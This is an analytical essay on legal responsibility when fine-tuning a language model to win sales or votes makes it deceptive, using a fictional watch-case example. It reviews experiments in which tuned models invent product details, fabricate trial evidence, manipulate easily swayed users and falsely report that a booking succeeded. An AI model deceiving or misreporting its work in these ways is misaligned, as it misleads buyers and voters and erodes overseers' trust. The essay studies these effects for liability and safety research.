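# Who is responsible when fine-tuning for sales or votes makes an AI model deceptive

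## The three parties and the case to be decided

Fine-tuning is the further training of an AI model that already works, usually to make it better at one particular job. Companies that build general-purpose language models (programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of it) often leave this step to their customers. A retailer might want product descriptions that sell, and a political campaign might want messages that win votes. Either can fine-tune a model on a record of what worked before. False claims sometimes work, so the model can start making them more often even though no one asked it to. Several organizations have then contributed to the result, and a court or regulator has to decide which of them is responsible.

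### A watch case

In this example, an online shop sells a protective case for a sports watch, the Garmin Fenix 5X. The listing does not include the case's material. A language model writes the sales pitch from that listing, and the pitch advertises a "soft and flexible silicone material".

A model actually wrote those words in an experiment that El and Zou (2025) describe in *Moloch's Bargain*. Before training, the model's pitch for the same case made no claim about the material. After one form of training, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials", and after another, it mentioned silicone. The prompt instructed the model to stay true to the description.

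The companies linked to the sentence are fictional. A developer released the model, a marketing firm trained it on data about which pitches had won customers, and the shop ran it. A buyer who wanted silicone paid $25 and received a case made of a harder plastic. The model's claim that the case was silicone is false because of what the case was made of. A gap in the listing alone would not make the claim false, since the model could have guessed correctly.

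### Who is who

The *developer* is the company that trains and releases the base model, the general-purpose model before anyone else retrains it. The *fine-tuner* is whoever retrains it on further data or feedback, here the marketing firm. The *deployer* is the business or campaign that puts the model in front of customers or voters, here the shop.

Writers use these words differently, which causes confusion. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the firm in the middle the "deployer" and the business that runs the model the "user". The EU AI Act defines a *provider*, who develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, and a *deployer*, who uses a system under its own authority. It defines no separate role for a fine-tuner, but a fine-tuner can become a provider. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorts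 AI incidents by the Act's definitions and also records an "upstream provider", the supplier of the component that failed, such as a general-purpose model inside another company's product.

One company can hold two or all three of these roles. A shop that downloads a model and trains it on its own sales records is both fine-tuner and deployer. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. Meta is both developer and fine-tuner, because it built the base model (a version of its Llama 2) and trained it on records of which Facebook ads people clicked. The deployer is harder to identify. Meta runs the model inside its own advertising software, but the advertiser enters the original text, edits or ignores the suggestions, and chooses at most five versions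 to run. The advertiser is probably the closer fit because it picks the words that Facebook users read, though a court could reasonably see the role as shared.

It is hard to say how often the roles fall to different companies. The best available figure comes from *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harm involving AI. The developer and deployer were the same in almost 45% of them, and neither was known in 9.4%. The remaining incidents did not necessarily all involve separate companies, because in some of them only one party was known. No one counted fine-tuners separately, and the database defines a developer as whoever produced all or part of the system, so the marketing firm in the watch case could be counted as a developer. Press coverage also favours surprising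 stories, so the database may miss ordinary false claims such as an invented watch-case material.

The same study reveals more about how companies respond when something goes wrong. Software for predicting sepsis in hospital patients made far more errors in use than its advertising suggested. A spokesperson for the developer replied that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice". When critics accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under the names of invented authors, the publisher's spokesperson said the articles came from an outside supplier, which had given assurances that humans wrote them. In the watch case, the developer can likewise point to the marketing firm's tuning, and the shop can say that it relied on what the marketing firm delivered.

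### Hosted and downloaded models

How much a developer could have known or prevented depends a great deal on where the tuning took place.

With *hosted* tuning, the marketing firm uploads its training examples to the developer's service. The developer trains the model on its own computers, keeps the tuned model and runs it on request, so it can inspect the examples, refuse the job or withdraw the model later. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to tune one of its models on election content. It accepted their sales job, and they found no comparable limit on tuning for sales, so the marketing firm's order would probably have been accepted too.

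With *downloaded* weights, the developer publishes the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and anyone can copy them and continue training the model on their own machines. This takes little equipment, as each tuning run by El and Zou on two downloadable models needed only an hour or two on a single specialised chip. The developer sees neither the training data nor the result and cannot recall the copies. It may attach licence conditions but is unlikely to learn of a breach unless somebody reports one.

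Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a fine-tuner can adapt a model without knowing how the developer built it, and that the developer may not know that the tuning is happening or what it is for. They connect this to a general reluctance in law to blame the makers of general-purpose tools for what others do with them. For example, people don't generally sue a telephone manufacturer over a crime planned by phone. But Wang and colleagues do not excuse developers, who still control what they release and on whom many smaller companies depend.

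The comparison to a telephone manufacturer fits a developer that releases weights for download better than one that hosts the fine-tuning. A telephone manufacturer doesn't receive a transcript of the call in advance, but a developer that hosts the tuning receives the training file. If the file pairs each listing with its winning pitch, the developer could notice that the pitches contain details the listings lack, though whether it should look is a separate question.

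Each of the three parties knows different things. According to Reed and colleagues, developers usually know their models' weaknesses but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable, and the businesses that use the AI know their own use best but may be unaware of faults that arose earlier. In the watch example, the developer presumably knows that its model sometimes invents details, and the marketing firm knows that it trained the model on sales. Only the shop, which has the product on its shelves, can easily find out what the watch case is made of. Reed and colleagues object to placing the whole burden on any one party, because that party would then answer for things outside its knowledge and control. They would keep the business that uses the AI primarily responsible and have regulators take more account of the companies behind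 the AI. One could reply that a party with incomplete knowledge can still ask questions, and that the shop could have checked the pitch against the product in a minute.

### How training on sales can reward a falsehood

No one in this story has to want a lie. In the simpler of the two training methods that El and Zou used, the model reads a listing and writes two pitches. Simulated customers, played by another language model, read both pitches and choose one. The pitch that the majority prefers goes into the training set and the other goes in the bin. Training then makes the model more likely to write pitches like the ones that survived. (The silicone sentence came from a variant in which the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.)

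The customers choose between the pitches without seeing the listing, so they cannot tell accurate details from invented ones. An invented detail that makes a pitch more appealing therefore helps it win. The instruction to stay true to the listing affects what the model writes, but it plays no part in the customers' choice.

A little arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose that a share *p* of the model's pitches contain an invented material, and that such a pitch beats an honest one with probability *w*. A surviving pitch contains an invention if both pitches did, or if one did and it won, so the share among the survivors is

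*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*w*.

With made-up figures of *p* = 2% and *w* = 60%, the share among the survivors is about 2.4%. The training set now contains about a fifth more inventions than the model's own writing did, and the model shifts towards it. The direction of the shift depends on *w*. If buyers notice inventions and punish them, so that *w* drops to 40%, the share falls to about 1.6% and the same training makes the model more honest. El and Zou acknowledge that real customers might use their knowledge of the world to catch and punish some inventions. It seems doubtful that many would catch an invented claim about the material of a watch case they have not yet touched.

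Commercial systems can have the same gap. The formula that Jiang and colleagues give for AdLlama scores each text on its predicted appeal to people who might click, then subtracts penalties for length and for drifting too far from the earlier version of the model. No term measures accuracy, though the drift penalty may prevent some wild inventions, and advertisers can still catch errors when they read the suggestions. In a ten-week test in 2024 with about 35,000 American advertisers, AdLlama's click rate was 6.7% higher than that of a model trained only to imitate good ads.

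Developers of such systems can add other goals. *RELATE* (2026) describes a system for writing advertisements that combines a reward for predicted conversions (purchases and similar actions) with rewards for quality and diversity, including one for relevance to the product. Rewarding relevance gives some protection against a pitch that wanders off the subject, but probably little against the silicone claim, since "silicone" is a relevant word in an advertisement for a watch case. A fine-tuner that wants accuracy has to check for it, and whether it did will matter when a court asks if it took reasonable care.

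### Deception without a deceiver

In everyday speech a deceiver knows the truth and means to hide it, but consumer law generally requires less. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the central US federal statute on the subject, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is important to their choice. The agency does not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. The European Union's rules on unfair commercial practices are broadly similar. Fraud is the main exception, because the claimant normally has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

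Under this test, the silicone claim looks deceptive if the material matters to buyers. "High-quality materials" is harder to judge. El and Zou place it in a grey area, and courts often treat vague praise as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on.

The buyer's case does not depend on whether the model "intended" to deceive. AI researchers do study whether models can hold something like a goal of misleading people, but the reasoning that a model writes out before its pitch may not reveal one. Reed and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of itself "has no necessary connection with the truth". The term *optimization-induced deception* avoids the question of intent. It means false or misleading output that becomes more common because someone trained a model to win sales, votes or attention, whether or not anyone wanted that output. What the people involved knew still matters. A marketing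 firm that saw the invented materials and carried on is in a worse position than one that never saw them.

Three terms from liability law come up repeatedly:

- *Strict liability* is liability for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless.
- *Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The harm generally has to be of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen, which is why the developer's distance from the sale matters so much.
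- *Pure economic loss* is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are often reluctant to award it in negligence and product-liability cases.

The buyer's $25 is pure economic loss. If she had chosen silicone because of an allergy and the plastic gave her a rash, she would have a physical injury and might be able to bring claims that she otherwise could not.

### The questions in order

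A decision-maker who faces the watch case, or its political counterpart, has to answer these questions:

1. Did false claims become more common after the tuning, and whose step caused the change?
2. Whose statement was the false claim? The shop published it, but the marketing firm may have been acting on the shop's behalf.
3. Which law covers it: consumer protection, product liability, AI legislation or, where the model was seeking votes, election law? The answer may turn on whether the tuning changed the model enough to make the fine-tuner its legal maker.
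4. What does that law require the claimant to prove about care or knowledge, and does it compensate the kind of loss that the claimant suffered?
5. If more than one company is liable, how should they divide the loss?

Lawmakers have a further question, which no single case can settle: should a developer owe any duty over how other companies fine-tune its model?

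## What experiments show about models trained to win customers and voters

If invented details help a pitch win, training on winning pitches will make such details more common. The experiment that produced the silicone pitch is still the most direct test of how often this happens when models are trained for sales or votes. Its main figures are less reliable than they appear, but later work with stronger training has found much larger effects.

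### The sales, election and social media tasks

In October 2025, El and Zou of Stanford University published results from training language models to write sales pitches from Amazon listings for electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download. Each of the three tasks had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

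OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini simulated the audience by playing 20 characters from a collection of dialogue personas. Each character commented on the two competing messages before choosing one. The characters are an odd substitute for electronics shoppers. The two examples El and Zou print are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

The simpler training method, which trains the model on the winning messages and the reasoning it wrote before them, is called rejection fine-tuning (RFT). It works by lowering a quantity called the loss:

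RFT loss = −average of log *P*(*m* | *a*)

Here *a* is the listing, biography or article, *m* is the winning message with its reasoning, and *P*(*m* | *a*) is the probability that the model writes *m* when given *a*. A lower loss means that winning messages have become more probable. The other method, text feedback (TFB), also trains the model to predict the characters' comments:

TFB loss = RFT loss − *λ* × average of [log *P*(*t*₁ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂) + … + log *P*(*t*₂₀ | *a*, *m*₁, *m*₂)]

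The comments are *t*₁ to *t*₂₀, the competing messages are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *λ* is the weight given to the comments (El and Zou set it to 1).

A stronger model, gpt-4o, then graded the messages for the test items by answering a yes-or-no question about each kind of harm. The table shows the share of messages it flagged, with the change relative to the untuned model in brackets.

| Harm | Model | Untuned | After RFT | After TFB |
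|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
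| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In an online survey, 38 participants compared pitches from the untuned Llama and its TFB version for 49 products. They preferred the tuned model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate in simulation. The training made the pitches more appealing to people, but the participants weren't spending their own money and weren't asked about accuracy.

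### How much weight the figures can bear

The paper's abstract reports that a "6.3% increase in sales" came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. El and Zou call the 6.3% figure an *excess win rate*. The tuned Llama's pitches beat the untuned model's in about 56.3% of contests, 6.3 points above the 50% expected by chance. Every simulated customer had to buy one of the two products, so total sales could not rise. It is unknown how much a real shop would gain when its customers can leave without buying.

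The 14.0% increase is a rise from roughly 23 flagged pitches in 1,024 to 27, and it comes entirely from one of three grading passes. In that pass, the grader flagged 1.76% of the untuned model's pitches and 2.73% of the tuned model's. In the other two, it flagged 2.54% for both models. A claimant who relied on the 14% figure would be easy to challenge in cross-examination. Qwen's increase under RFT, from about 9 pitches to 15, did appear in all three passes.

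Those passes repeat only the grading. El and Zou report no repeat training runs, so nobody knows how much the results would vary if they tuned the same model again. The results also depend on which test items were sampled. By a rough calculation that treats the items as independent, chance in that sampling could account for every increase in the table except the rise in Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation, from about 17 to 49.

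The abstract also combines figures from different tuned models. The 6.3% sales gain comes from Llama trained with RFT, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation comes from Llama trained with TFB. For elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with TFB, but the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populist rhetoric come from Qwen with RFT. Only the social media figures all describe one model. Matching the figures correctly doesn't always weaken the result, since the Llama model with the 4.9% vote gain produced 26.2% more disinformation. In sales, however, Qwen with RFT had the largest increase in misrepresentation but a win rate of only 50.08%, so a marketing firm using it would make more false claims and gain practically no customers.

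The results also depend on what the grader counted. For disinformation, it flagged any number missing from the source text, so it would flag a correct figure from elsewhere but miss an invented endorsement. For sales, it assessed whether the pitch recommended or justified unfair or deceptive conduct, which doesn't directly test whether a product detail is true, such as whether a watch case is silicone. Still, the grader's answers matched human judgements on 18 of 20 sales examples. Populism is a separate matter, because a slogan about taking the country back may contain no false claim.

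Llama's social media disinformation fell under both methods, so training for approval does not always push a model towards falsehood. El and Zou acknowledge that the strength of the effect also depends on the audience and the type of harm. When they replaced the characters with bare demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and town or country), sales misrepresentation still rose by 18.0% on average, but election disinformation did not change on average.

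El and Zou did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches, so they cannot separate the effect of rewarding winners from the effect of extra training in general. This matters when a claimant has to prove whose action caused a deception.

### Stronger training, larger effects

El and Zou's method is mild because the model makes only one pass through a set of winning messages. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly tries something, receives a score and adjusts, which gives it many more chances to discover what works. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B and a smaller related model to persuade in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*.

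Wei and colleagues used cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, whose historical trial records supply a fixed list of evidence for each case. The model in training played the prosecutor, and another model played a juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's score was almost entirely the rise in that probability. Because the evidence list was fixed, the researchers could identify invented evidence much more reliably than in an open-ended sales pitch.

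Qwen3-8B moved a juror who began at 10% up by an average of 37 percentage points before training and 86 after it. Its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. When Wei and colleagues asked the tuned model to persuade a buyer to view a house, a task it had not been trained on, it also made more than twice as many fabricated claims as it had before training. Fabrication and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with a persuaded juror, but so was logical argument, and the score did not distinguish between them.

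Wei and colleagues then tried to prevent the problem:

- Instructions that defined the forbidden tactics helped before training, but the benefit faded as training went on. El and Zou's instruction to stay true to the description had a similar weakness.
- Training the model to recognise fabricated evidence made it nearly perfect at recognising it. It used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before.
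- Deducting points for each forbidden tactic that a grader spotted cut their number by more than half. The model also became less persuasive than it would have been without the penalty. Starting with a set of honest example arguments recovered some of the loss.

Even with the penalty, distortions were harder to remove than threats and pressure. The same model acted as juror, assigned the penalties and measured the final result, so an independent grader might find a smaller improvement. The penalty is still a practical option for fine-tuners, but it makes the model somewhat less persuasive, which gives a marketing firm a commercial reason to skip it.

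### Tests on human audiences

A simulated juror may be fooled by things that would not fool people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed a political issue with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated their agreement before and after. The researchers then used another model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

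In one method, researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to predict which reply would move a person's opinion most. At each turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by a modest 2.22 points. The method is legally awkward because a campaign could use it to optimise a model's output for votes without fine-tuning the model that writes the replies.

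Hackenburg and colleagues also tried a method closer to El and Zou's, training Llama models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. Accuracy rose by 4.89 points, with no clear gain in persuasiveness. The earlier experiment included larger models such as GPT-4o, so the Llama models may have been imitating more accurate ones. The result gives courts reason not to assume that training on successful messages always makes a model less truthful.

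OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower, a much larger drop than the earlier 2.22 points. Outsiders do not know what OpenAI changed in its training. If a campaign had tuned the newer version and someone had compared the result with the older one, they could have blamed the campaign for a decline that began with the developer.

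Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the falsehoods were mostly a by-product. Persuasive models made more factual claims, which gave them more chances to be wrong. When the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. If they are right, the silicone pitch might have won because it offered a concrete detail, and a true detail would have worked as well.

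### False claims without tuning, and tuning without more of them

Some models make false claims for a business without any retraining. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers tested 18 models as customer-service agents. They asked each model a neutral question to confirm it knew what the customer was owed, such as a refund to the original card. They then gave it a private business objective that favoured a different outcome, without telling it to lie. GPT-5.5 never made a false claim in these conversations, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in more than half. Without the business objective, false claims were rare.

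The same researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models El and Zou used, to reach the company's preferred outcomes. Its rate of false claims under the business objective barely changed, from 51% to 52%, with a margin of error of eight or nine points either way. Tuning it towards what customers were owed lowered the rate to 40%. The base model had reached the company's preferred outcome in only 10% of its practice conversations, so there were few examples to copy, and the researchers warn that other training might well increase the rate. Still, the result is a counterexample to the idea that tuning for business goals reliably makes a model more deceptive.

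Models also often make false claims when they deal with one another. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that 12.6% of 2,583 emails between AI agents in a simulated market were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims, although the simulation was not designed to provoke them. A developer or fine-tuner accused of causing deception could reasonably offer the shop's instructions or the setting as another explanation.

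### Narrow training with broad effects

El and Zou call their result *emergent misalignment*, but the term usually refers to the more surprising finding that training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave on unrelated ones. They tested each model only on the task it was trained for. Wei and colleagues' work is a better example because the behavior carried over from a courtroom to a house sale.

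In the best-known case, from February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and found that training on wrong advice also caused it. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. This is a concern for anyone fine-tuning a model, because a person skimming the training file would miss subtle errors.

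According to *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), mixing as little as 1% of misaligned examples into ordinary training data made a model less honest. The training set in the watch example could easily contain that share of invented details, though inventing the material of a watch's case may influence a model less than the examples in that study did.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, carried out the broadest comparison, with eight downloadable models and thirteen datasets. They measured each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

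change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Qwen3-8B scored 0.41 on deception. If a model deceived in half of its test answers before tuning, that score would mean it deceived in about 70% afterwards. Deception increased in all eight models, although the newest Qwen model scored only 0.005, perhaps because the tuning method reached less of its unusual architecture. Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the same questions with good answers and saw almost no broad misbehaviour. This comparison, which El and Zou lacked, suggests that the content of the data matters more than retraining itself.

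These results do not apply directly to a marketing firm, because the datasets contained bad material by design, whereas most winning pitches are presumably honest. The effect is also less consistent than the early reports implied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 downloadable models. Domingues and colleagues trained each model once per dataset and note that measured rates can change with the grader and the threshold for a bad answer.

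### What a developer could have foreseen, and when

Foreseeability in negligence concerns the kind of harm, not its exact details, so it is probably best dated from November 2024. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and gave poor ratings when the model mentioned it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The watch-case buyer likewise bases her choice on a statement she cannot check.

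Williams and colleagues also showed why a developer's routine tests might miss the problem. In a task that resembled therapy, only 2% of users were easy to manipulate, and the model learned to behave badly with them while acting normally with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to flag the manipulative models. Filtering the training data or mixing in safety examples helped in some tasks but led to subtler manipulation in others.

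A developer can no longer easily argue that a chatbot reporting a false booking is too different from an advertisement or a campaign speech. The political results that Hackenburg and colleagues released in July 2025, which the journal *Science* published later that year, weakened that argument. It became hard to sustain in October 2025, when El and Zou tuned two widely available models explicitly for sales and elections. Their paper was on the programme of ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

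Developers also had evidence from their own work. OpenAI's researchers published their work on bad advice in June 2025. Meta had tested its click-trained advertising model in 2024, so it knew that businesses wanted this kind of tuning. Jiang and colleagues say they trained the model on clicks because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal. A click is even weaker evidence than a purchase that the customer received what the advertisement promised.

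When the developer acted matters as much as when the research was published. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, four months before Williams and colleagues published, and could not recall the copies. Alibaba released Qwen3 in spring 2025, when the general warning was public but the sales experiment was not. A developer that hosts fine-tuning decides anew on each job, so the relevant knowledge is what was available on the day it accepted the marketing firm's file.

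This research would not have let a developer predict the silicone claim, or even be sure that tuning a model for a particular sales job would make it less truthful. But the developer could have foreseen a risk large enough to justify comparing the model's claims with the product listings before and after tuning. Since Wei and colleagues published their penalty results in October 2026, anyone who trains a model to persuade has also had a harder time arguing that there was no known way to reduce the falsehoods.

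## Proving whose step caused the deception

Even if a developer could have foreseen false claims, a claimant in negligence must still show that the developer's conduct helped cause the one in dispute. Courts usually start with the "but-for" test, which is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats this test as a fundamental requirement for liability. In the watch case, the first question is whether the pitch would have mentioned silicone if the marketing firm had never tuned the model.

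Anyone with the right files can test whether fine-tuning caused the deception by running the untuned model on the same listing a thousand times. Courts can rarely test causation this way. In a smoking case, for example, no one can rerun the smoker's life without the cigarettes.

### The files to preserve

A faithful rerun needs everything that shaped the pitch:

- the base model, in the exact version that the marketing firm started from
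- the tuned weights, with any versions saved during training
- the training data and the reward, meaning the rule that decided which pitches won
- the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before each job) and the listing as it stood that day
- the settings, such as "temperature", which controls how much the output varies from one run to the next
- the logs of what the model wrote and what the shop published

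The training data should include the losing pitches, which El and Zou's method discards. Without them, nobody can tell whether customers favoured invented details. The logs matter because an employee of the shop could have added "silicone" to an honest draft, and the logs can show whether the employee or the model wrote it.

Researchers already keep records like these. The public files for *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) include the exact prompts, a manifest of each run and complete transcripts for every model and condition. Lack of storage is rarely a good excuse for a fine-tuner not to keep records, because LoRA, a common technique that El and Zou used, puts the changes in an add-on file far smaller than the model itself.

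In US federal litigation, a company must preserve relevant electronic records once it can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If it loses them, the judge can tell the jury to assume the lost records were unfavourable to the company, but only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. Routine deletion before anyone complains usually carries no penalty, and companies rarely anticipate a lawsuit over a purchase as small as a $25 watch case.

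### Changing one element at a time

The tester runs the base model and the tuned model on the same listing, with the same system prompt and settings, and counts how often each one names a material that the listing doesn't mention. The tester should decide what counts before looking at any output. If only the word "silicone" counts, a base model that sometimes writes "leather" scores zero even though it makes much the same error.

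People can easily mistake the effect of the system prompt for the effect of the tuning, because a business may introduce both on the same day. Suppose that a tester finds these rates of invented materials (the figures are made up):

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt that stresses sales |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 1% |
| Tuned model | 1% | 6% |

The tuning and the sales prompt together raise the rate of invented claims from 0.5% in the model as the developer released it to 6% in the model as the shop ran it. Comparing only those two rates could lead someone to blame the tuning for the whole rise. With the sales prompt in place, the tuning raises the rate from 1% to 6%, and adding the prompt to the tuned model raises it by the same amount. Five of every six invented claims would therefore disappear without the tuning, and five of every six would disappear without the prompt. Both are but-for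 causes of most of the invented claims, and their shares add up to well over 100%, so a factor's share of causation can't be treated as its share of the damages.

The prompt can be the larger cause. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* also reports tuning a second model, Qwen3.5-27B, towards business goals. Its rate of false claims was 21% before the tuning and 23% to 25% after. The paper presents this as directional evidence only, but at face value at least 84 of every 100 false claims by the tuned model would have appeared without the tuning. In the paper's wider tests, models rarely made false claims unless the prompt gave them a business objective.

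The tester can also change the listing. If adding "hard plastic" to it makes the tuned model write "plastic", the shop's incomplete listing was also a but-for cause of the silicone claim. The tester could also tune another copy of the base model on randomly chosen pitches, a comparison that El and Zou left out. Testing versions saved during training can show when the behaviour appeared. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) uses such versions of open models to trace when in training a tendency to flatter or agree with users arises.

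A claimant who never tests the base model makes it easier for the defendant to blame that model. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual’s Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on a legal blog, discusses a similar problem in cancer and birth-defect cases, where a genetic mutation might explain the illness without the defendant's product. In August 2025, an Illinois jury found for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim in a case where the plaintiff had not taken a genetic test. The marketing firm could similarly argue that the base model might have invented the silicone by itself and that the buyer never checked.

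### Hacker and Holweg's rule

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, turn this comparison into a rule for dividing liability, with European law in mind. If the unmodified model does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, the fine-tuner alone is liable. If it does, the developer is liable. If the fine-tuner makes an existing risk worse, both may be liable for the whole loss.

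One of their examples is a chatbot that assesses whether people qualify for car insurance. If the chatbot discriminates only after a company has tuned it on the company's own past decisions, they hold the company responsible. If the original model already discriminated, they hold the developer ultimately responsible.

The rule is easy to apply at the extremes and gives developers a reason to keep old models. But "statistically significant" is ambiguous because Hacker and Holweg do not specify the comparison. If the base model's rate only has to be above zero, a single genuine "silicone" is enough. If the test is whether that rate is lower than the tuned model's, a developer whose model invents materials in 2% of pitches could escape responsibility because the tuned version does so in 6%. A small test also favours the developer. Fifty runs without a "silicone" do not rule out a true rate of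 5%, so a court should insist on a minimum number of runs and decide in advance what rate would matter.

Hacker and Holweg also assume that the developer no longer controls the tuned model and gave its users adequate instructions. This fits cases where someone downloads the weights and tunes them, but a developer that hosts the tuned model still has control, so a clean test result for the base model should protect it less from liability.

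Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit the original versions of their models, so that these could be compared with the fine-tuned versions. They consider the storage manageable, at gigabytes to terabytes per model, whereas the training data would be too large and too sensitive to upload. If a developer registered no model, its product could be presumed defective, or the developer could be presumed at fault. It would then have to prove that the base model does not produce the output at issue, either with verifiable documents or by showing its evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. The presumption would need new legislation, since Hacker and Holweg think courts are unlikely to infer it from a voluntary scheme.

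The repository would be most useful for hosted models, which outsiders cannot copy. For a model that anyone can download, it would mainly provide an undisputed reference version. It would also preserve only the original model, not the fine-tuned version that investigators need to compare with it. Hacker and Holweg suggest a second voluntary register for modified models, but it would record only their core features, and they attach no presumption to it. A marketing firm could therefore delete its tuned weights without any disadvantage under the proposal, even though those weights are the evidence most likely to incriminate it.

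### From a rate to a probability

Suppose the base model never writes "silicone" in 1,000 tries. If its true rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, so the true rate is probably below 0.3%. When the word never appears, dividing three by the number of tries gives this limit, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.

"Probably" is imprecise here, because the 5% is the chance of a clean result if the true rate is 0.3%, not the chance that the true rate is above 0.3%. The 2025 edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for American judges, warns against this kind of confusion. Tortini quotes the warning and notes that the same chapter's glossary still defines a confidence interval incorrectly. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and reproduce the conditions of the sale.

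When both models make false claims, the tester needs the relative risk (*RR*), which is the tuned model's rate divided by the base model's. The share of the tuned model's false claims that are due to the tuning is

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*.

If the base model makes 20 false claims in 1,000 pitches and the tuned model makes 30, the relative risk is 1.5. Twenty of the 30 would have appeared anyway, so the tuning accounts for 10, or a third. In most civil cases the claimant has to show that the tuning more likely than not caused the false claim. Statistics alone are enough only if the relative risk exceeds 2, because only then does the tuning account for more than half of the false claims.

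The table below shows the formula's results for three of the increases that El and Zou measured. The last column shows how many outputs a tester would need from each model to detect the increase reliably.

| Increase after tuning | Relative risk | Share due to tuning | Outputs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales misrepresentation (TFB) | 1.14 | 12% | 36,500 |
| Qwen, sales misrepresentation (RFT) | 1.57 | 36% | 6,700 |
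| Qwen, social media disinformation (TFB) | 2.89 | 65% | 500 |

Only the social media result is above the halfway mark. If the marketing firm's tuning had the same average effect as either sales result, a buyer who relied only on that average would fail to prove causation.

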